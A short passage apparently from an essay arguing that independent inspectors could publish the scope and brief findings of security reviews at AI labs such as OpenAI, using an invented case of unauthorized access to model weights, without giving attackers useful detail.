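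An inspector can earn some of that trust by publishing the inspection's scope, who paid for it, which records the company refused to provide and who made the redactions. The findings can be short. In the invented case above, the inspector could report that more than 200 unauthorized people had been able to open GPT-4's weights for over four months, that OpenAI had closed the gap, and that the surviving logs showed no copying. The public would learn far more from that than from Saunders's sentence, and it would give an attacker almost no help.

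OpenAI also has less reason to keep a flaw secret if it fixed the flaw years ago. Hacktron has already published an account of how it reached OpenAI's code store in 2026. If the flaws Saunders knew about are gone from all of OpenAI's systems, the company could let an inspector describe them in full.
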